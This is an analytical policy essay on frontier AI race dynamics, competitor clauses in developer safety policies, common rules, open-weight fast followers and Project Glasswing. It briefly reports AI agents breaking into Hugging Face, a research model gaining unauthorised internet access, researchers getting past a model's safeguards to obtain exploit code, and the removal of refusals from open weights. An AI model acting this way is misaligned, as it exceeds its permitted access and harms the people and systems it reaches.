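These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't real-world estimates. The model assumes that one winner takes everything, that each team chooses once and can't respond to the others, and that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. It also does not cover what the winner does with a safe AI. A lone leader that uses it to seize power counts as a success, so the model leaves out the danger that worried Sacks most.

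An even better reply in defense of the no-winner argument is that the race is dangerous because the first team to finish gains a huge prize, and lasting parity would mean there is no such prize. In the model, if a team loses little by coming second, e is small and the risk falls. I think this reply overstates how much parity reduces the risk, but only because companies act on what they expect, and several of them behave as though the prize exists.

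 Gan's model below puts numbers on this by varying how much arriving first is worth.

### What later models change

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that choose how fast to go while their spending on safety stays fixed. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on more capable models. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

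A lab slows down by another month only if the delay removes enough accumulated hazard (the monthly risk rates added up). Under a rule that moves every lab together, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, which is simply the monthly discount rate r. For one of N racing labs, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how much arriving early matters. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by about 1 + κ. With κ at 7.5%, a lab a full year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. The second term is the business the lab hopes to take from rivals. With three labs, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the total is about 8.3%, or 33 times what the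 common rule requires.

| Arrangement | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with no reward for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are inputs rather than findings. If being early were half as decisive, the chance of catastrophe with three racing labs would fall from 75% to 49%. A smaller prize therefore makes the race safer, as defenders of parity argue, but the prize would have to almost disappear before the risk came close to that under a common rule.

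Gan also finds that the race would disappear if every lab published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. Parity does not end the race when each company still hopes to get ahead, as the leading developers do. They keep their best methods secret and overtake one another every few months.

In a related result, Choi and colleagues find that a firm with a safe product gains more by rushing its release when its technology is similar to its rival's. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market, and this matters most if the rival's product is also safe, since an unsafe product would have to be withdrawn anyway. Similar technology makes it more likely that both products are safe. They also find the opposite problem in some cases, where each firm waits for the other to release first and reveal the dangers.

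In some models, close rivals can restrain each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and face no danger as long as the more advanced one stays within what safety research can handle. Both race if the risk beyond that point is low and hold back if it is high, while at levels in between either outcome can sustain itself. Holding back works because a firm that starts racing gains little before the other races to catch up. If a firm can hide its progress, it can build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

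This reverses one of Armstrong and colleagues' conclusions, that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. Their teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take more risk. In the later model, firms can respond to one another, and for that they need to see what their rivals are doing. Real developers respond to one another repeatedly, so the later model seems closer to their situation. It also provides a reason for disclosure rules that doesn't depend on there being a single winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing tends to produce secrecy, which would hide the information firms need.

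Visibility may still not be enough. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop for good but doubt whether their rival ever would. If trust is low enough, neither stops and disaster is certain. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects to lose more than it gains, because a rival's disaster would harm it even if it stopped. But limiting each firm's computing power could make firms less safe in a market with few competitors, since they may spend part of any extra resources on safety, according to the University of Chicago's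 *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

There is little evidence about how people behave in AI races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race responded to what their opponents had just done, and were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. This could make parity safer, because close rivals are never far behind, or more dangerous, because when the lead changes every few months, some developer has always recently lost it.

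### Harm without a dominant actor

In some accounts, AI goes badly without an accident or a single winner. In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined companies handing their management to AI one after another, because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, grow very fast, and eventually use up resources people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. No system seizes power, and stopping one company only lets another take its place.

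*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends its argument about automated armies to workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose some of their reasons to care what people want. These losses can reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to change the laws that protect workers.

One reply is that people would still own the companies and vote for the governments, and could ask their own AI systems for warning. Norway's oil income makes its government less dependent on taxing workers, and the country is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and many other oil states are not democracies. Nobody can test these accounts yet, and they require AI to replace people far more completely than it has so far. They do show that power could be balanced among AI developers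 without being balanced between AI and everyone else. Current rules for frontier developers wouldn't do much about this either, since a requirement to report dangerous incidents doesn't help if no incident occurs.

### Competitor clauses in company safety policies

The racing models predict that a developer will lower its precautions when its rivals do. The largest developers have written something like this into their safety policies.

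OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI began rewriting the policy in August 2026. It was still applying the policy on 1 September, when it classified a new model under it in *Path to Astra*.

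Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser. It said that some precautions would benefit society much less if other developers didn't take them, and that the company's adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the industry.

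Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that its own contribution to the risk would be small if a rival was already acting dangerously. That is a good argument about misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model without safeguards. It is much weaker for accidents. If a careless rival has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a careful developer has an independent 5% chance, the combined risk is 24%. If the careful developer becomes equally careless, the combined risk rises by half, to 36%.

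These clauses permit companies to lower their safeguards, but they don't prove that any company has done so. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on its own from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. So a developer with close rivals can stop for eleven days. Stopping for a year would be harder, and Anthropic has ruled out doing so alone. In June 2026 it said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but that a slowdown would need worldwide coordination to avoid helping the "least cautious" catch up, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

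### Rules that bind every leader at once

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he answered "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

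A common rule is more useful when developers are close in capability. A developer with a long lead can choose to give up some of it to work on safety. A developer whose rival is only three points behind can't do so for long without falling back. A rule that binds them all lets each work on safety while keeping roughly the same position. To this extent, parity strengthens the case for regulation, contrary to the no-winner argument.

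Such a rule has to limit what the companies compete on. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in September. Gan points out that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, making all three labs spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The labs offset part of the gain by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe remains far above the 6% under a common rule on speed.

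OpenAI has since moved toward limits of the second kind. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on development, with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Altman and Brockman called for developers to agree on limits and to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not say where the first limit should be. A model's skill at predicting text isn't the same as its ability to do harm, so other tests would be needed alongside perplexity.

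When the leading companies ask for common limits, the worry about regulatory capture applies again, because holding everyone to the same pace protects those already in front. But the companies may have an honest reason to ask. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each firm would prefer a slower race, but none can slow it alone. A law would also be safer than a private agreement among competitors to hold back their products, which could violate antitrust law and would leave the companies to police themselves.

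The case for a common rule also depends on the level of risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers that take precautions move more slowly than those that don't, and rules improve the outcome only for some combinations of risk and race length. Where the danger is small, a rule that slows everyone mostly delays the benefits. That is a reason to begin with disclosure and reserve limits on speed for dangers that testing has confirmed.

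Gan's 6% figure is for a rule that binds every lab in the race. When only one lab holds back, its rivals slow down less, if at all, and most of the benefit is lost.

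## Whether rules on a few firms work when others follow within months

If developers outside a law's reach publish equally capable weights within months, a rule on a few firms causes little delay and may reduce those firms' lead. This fast-follower argument does not depend on whether anyone will gain a decisive lead. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag at 4 to 8 months, so the value of such a rule depends on what a government can do in that time.

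### Sacks and the release of Kimi K3

The argument reached its largest audience in July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The next day David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, wrote that America was "tying itself in knots". He meant bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He added that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

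Axios read the post as a reply to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks still wanted to address risks "in a targeted way", so he objected mainly to approval before release.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is poor evidence that regulation had harmed America. The federal government first restricted a model in June, and a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes more than a month to train. K3 is much better evidence that American rules don't bind foreign developers. No American approval process could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights, which it has since done, as The Decoder reports in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

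### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded much of this in issue 465 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He wrote that most ideas about AI policy and safety assume a small number of companies whose services a government can influence, for example by requiring them to screen requests or check customers' identities. Widely available models as capable as K3, he wrote, "completely change this". His concession carries some weight because Anthropic has asked for this kind of regulation.

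The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards when someone gets around them, and withdraw the model. None of this works on a copy that someone runs privately. Users can often remove refusals trained into the weights, and even with those refusals intact, safeguards barely impeded UK AISI's hacking tests of open models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. The attempts were also cheap, with a long simulated attack costing about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

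Developers can still take some precautions before release. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the spread of hacking skill but did not stop it.

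Dean Ball, who had argued in 2025 for rules on the largest developers, was OpenAI's head of strategic futures by the time K3 appeared. In posts that Mowshowitz reprints, he called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable". He thought models as capable as K3 made the world slightly more dangerous, though not enough for most people to notice. He also thought the technology was approaching a point where publishing frontier weights would be too risky.

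Ball also argued that open-weight models slow progress at the frontier because companies will invest less in building what others give away. Kristian Stout disagrees in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an essay on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market. Stout's example is Linux, which is free and copies many functions of Windows. Companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it. The example shows that free software can support profitable businesses, but it doesn't show whether those businesses would pay for the next frontier model.

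### The preparation window

Even a short lag is useful if defenders can prepare after a capability appears in controlled models and before it becomes freely available without safeguards. In cybersecurity, for example, they can use the controlled models to find and fix flaws before attackers find them.

Before defenders can prepare for a new capability, the first developers to reach it must test for it, tell the people who would need to respond, and give defenders access. If a developer takes two months to do this and a follower publishes an equally capable model after six, defenders have four months to prepare. A rule that requires early testing and reporting can give them more time without slowing the follower.

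A new capability stays contained only until someone releases it without controls. If three American developers have the same capability and two hold it back, the third can still release it, which is another reason for a rule that binds them all. Theft would also end containment, which is a reason to require strong security for unreleased weights.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed in Project Glasswing

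The best test so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing. The company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to organizations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic itself also used the model to scan open-source projects.

The model found flaws much faster than people could fix them. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

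Companies did better with their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of a separate Anthropic service, which used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 open-source flaws of all severities and knew of fixes for 629, about 12%. Its separate public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck compared those 217 with all 37,966 of the model's findings, which gives 0.6%. The comparison is unfair because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of those findings.

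Even 12% understates how many of the flaws maintainers will eventually fix. In early September the ledger listed about 2,100 flaws as reported (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so well over half of the reports listed by November were less than two months old. Researchers usually give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. But even if all 629 known fixes were for the older reports, maintainers would have fixed only about 30% of those.

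VulnCheck also points out that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. Such reports take time that maintainers need for real ones. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and it doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic had suggested. But the low number could equally mean that the fixes came in time.

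All these counts leave out much of the project. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the public figures exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. So the project may have worked well for large software companies but badly for volunteers.

The window for the most advanced hacking skills lasted at least three and a half months, since K3 still lacked them when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in late July. A company with its own engineers could fix a great deal in that time. Open-source projects were short of people to check reports and write fixes, so a rule requiring developers to share access would do more good if someone also paid for that work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a shift from finding flaws toward fixing them.

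No law required Anthropic to undertake Glasswing. It is evidence that defenders can use time to prepare, but it doesn't prove that regulation is the only way to give them that time.

### The June 2026 restriction and the voluntary review

The American government intervened more forcefully in June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says the restriction lasted two weeks, while DW puts it at about three. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but those for the executive order and OpenAI come from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

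| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order setting up a voluntary review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
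| 30 June | The government lifts the restriction |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 8 July | Axios reports that OpenAI may release GPT-5.6 widely |

The restriction therefore lasted 18 days, and the public went without Fable 5 for 19.

The government used export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. He finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain, because using a model over the internet may not count as an export.

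The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to other models, and every one it tested could do it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Sacks described the government's account, which was much graver. He said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

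If Anthropic's tests are right, the order is a clear case of futility, because it took away an American model over something a Chinese model could also do. It also cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5 for two weeks of the time they had to prepare. But the order did lead Anthropic to train a new filter for Fable 5, which blocks the method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. No government could have made the same change to every private copy of an open-weight model.

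The executive order asked developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The order expressly ruled out a mandatory license. The Center for American Progress argues that the review is voluntary "in name only", because a company that has watched the government shut down a rival's model can hardly refuse a request. In August the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework but did not publish it.

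Mowshowitz reports that Moonshot did not submit K3 for the voluntary review, and Ball joked, "I guess the program really is voluntary". The review had the most influence over developers that already worked with the government, and it had no influence over Moonshot, which was about to publish its model's weights.

### How much a delay costs the leader

Unlike a rule that slows research, a review that delays every release by a month lets the developer keep working on its next model. Its public releases therefore stay one month behind their old schedule, however many models are reviewed. If other developers' releases had trailed by six months, they would trail by five from then on.

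A rule that slows research does lasting damage to a lead. Suppose it reduces the leader's pace by a fraction f, while a follower L months behind keeps its own pace. After t months the leader is ft months behind its old schedule, so the follower catches up after

t = L/f

If the leader slowed by 10%, a follower six months behind would catch up in five years, and with a 25% slowdown it would catch up in two. A follower that relied on distilling the leader's models would take longer.

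The 19 days without Fable 5 hurt Anthropic's business, but even if research stopped completely, they would have shortened a six-month lead by only about a tenth. Publishing a safety plan is a far smaller burden on a leading developer. Sacks's warning about losing the race is therefore strongest as an argument against rules that limit research or leave developers waiting indefinitely for approval, and weak as an argument against disclosure requirements.

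### Whether California or the European Union can reach Moonshot

When K3 came out, Ball wondered whether California's attorney general or the European Union's AI Office would try to make Moonshot comply with their rules. As written, the rules don't exempt Moonshot for being based in Beijing. The EU AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It exempts open-weight models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it trains and doesn't require the developer to be in California, though a court there would still need jurisdiction over the company.

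The compute thresholds may matter more than geography. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, meaning a word or part of a word. K3 uses only about 50 billion of its parameters at a time. To pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations, Moonshot would have had to train it on

10^26 / (6 × 5 × 10^10) ≈ 330 trillion tokens

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, its 2025 model, on 15.5 trillion tokens. So unless later stages of training used an enormous amount of compute, K3 probably falls outside SB 53 altogether. The European threshold is ten times lower and corresponds to about 33 trillion tokens, so K3 could be on either side of it. The European Commission could designate K3 even if it falls below the threshold.

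Mowshowitz expects Moonshot not to comply and neither government to act for now. They would have some leverage if they tried, because Moonshot sells subscriptions abroad and has told investors it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong. A fine or the loss of the European market would hurt the company. A regulator could also act against European companies that offer K3 to customers, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

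China's government has the most power over Moonshot. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. These proposals were drafts and might not cover general-purpose models. Still, a developer outside American law may be regulated elsewhere, and an agreement with China could cover companies that California can't regulate.

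### Hosting, chips, access and resilience

Governments can also act on other parts of the supply chain. Each point of control has a different gap.

| Point of control | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that run models for others | Misuse by customers who lack their own hardware | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| Chips | Some training of new models, and some large-scale use | Use of published weights on chips people already have |
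| Access to closed models | Misuse of those models, and large-scale distillation | Use of rival models, and independent discovery |
| Resilience | Some of the damage from any model, whoever built it | Attacks for which no good defence exists |

Hosting is a more promising target for regulation than it may seem, because the largest open-weight models are hard to run. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, a common format, so holding them requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent that hardware or use someone else's service. But a government or a well-funded criminal group could run the model without a cooperative host, and smaller models, which need less hardware, keep improving.

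An outright ban on hosting Chinese models would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in its response to a break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). American officials had earlier considered allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, but other officials blocked the idea. Mowshowitz thinks these conditions would have amounted to a ban and sent the business elsewhere.

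Chip controls work earlier, by making the next model harder to train, but they depend on enforcement. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Moonshot had built K3 with banned Nvidia chips, a claim Nvidia's chief executive disputed. The controls may also have encouraged open releases. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching K3 because it lacked computing power. A company that can't serve its own customers has a reason to let others run its model, and Ball thinks a shortage of computing power is partly why China allows open releases.

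Stout prefers policing access to closed models. He points out that American law offers few ways to ban a model file that anyone can download for free. Putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List limits what Americans can sell to it, but doesn't stop them from downloading its model. A ban under emergency economic powers would face an exemption for informational materials, which courts used to block parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions. A company that runs a closed model can see new accounts, payments and patterns of use. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, used by three Chinese developers including Moonshot.

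This is a good argument about distillation, but it hardly addresses people misusing K3 on their own computers. It also doesn't remove the case for frontier-targeted rules, since the closed models most worth distilling come from a few developers. A law requiring them to detect fraudulent accounts would be another frontier-targeted rule. Stout expects companies to improve their security faster than legislators can act. Companies do have a strong commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their models, but a weaker one to prevent harm to strangers.

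Resilience is the only one of these approaches that works against open, foreign and stolen models alike. Glasswing is one example. Another is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the heads of several AI companies called for in an open letter in June. Both can begin before a dangerous open-weight model exists. But they take time and money, and screening helps only if DNA manufacturers take part.

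### Which harms a short delay reduces

The value of a few months' delay depends on whether anyone can use it to reduce the danger permanently. Suppose an open-weight model would cause the same amount of damage every month for ten years. Delaying its release by six months avoids 6 of those 120 months of damage, or 5%. If defenders also use the delay to fix enough flaws to halve the later damage, they avoid the equivalent of another 57 months, for a total of 52.5%.

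Delay helps most with software flaws, since a fix can protect every user who installs it. It can also help banks prepare for new kinds of fraud, but it does much less about a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Six months may be enough to extend DNA screening, but probably not to develop, test and manufacture vaccines against pathogens that nobody has identified. If such a model is coming, a rule on today's leaders can only postpone the danger, and preventing it would take an agreement that also covered the followers.

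A third group of harms happens inside the regulated company. The Hugging Face break-in was one, and a secret loyalty or a loss of control over automated research would be others. Rules about testing, security or internal use can reduce these risks as soon as they take effect, however quickly competitors match the company's models.
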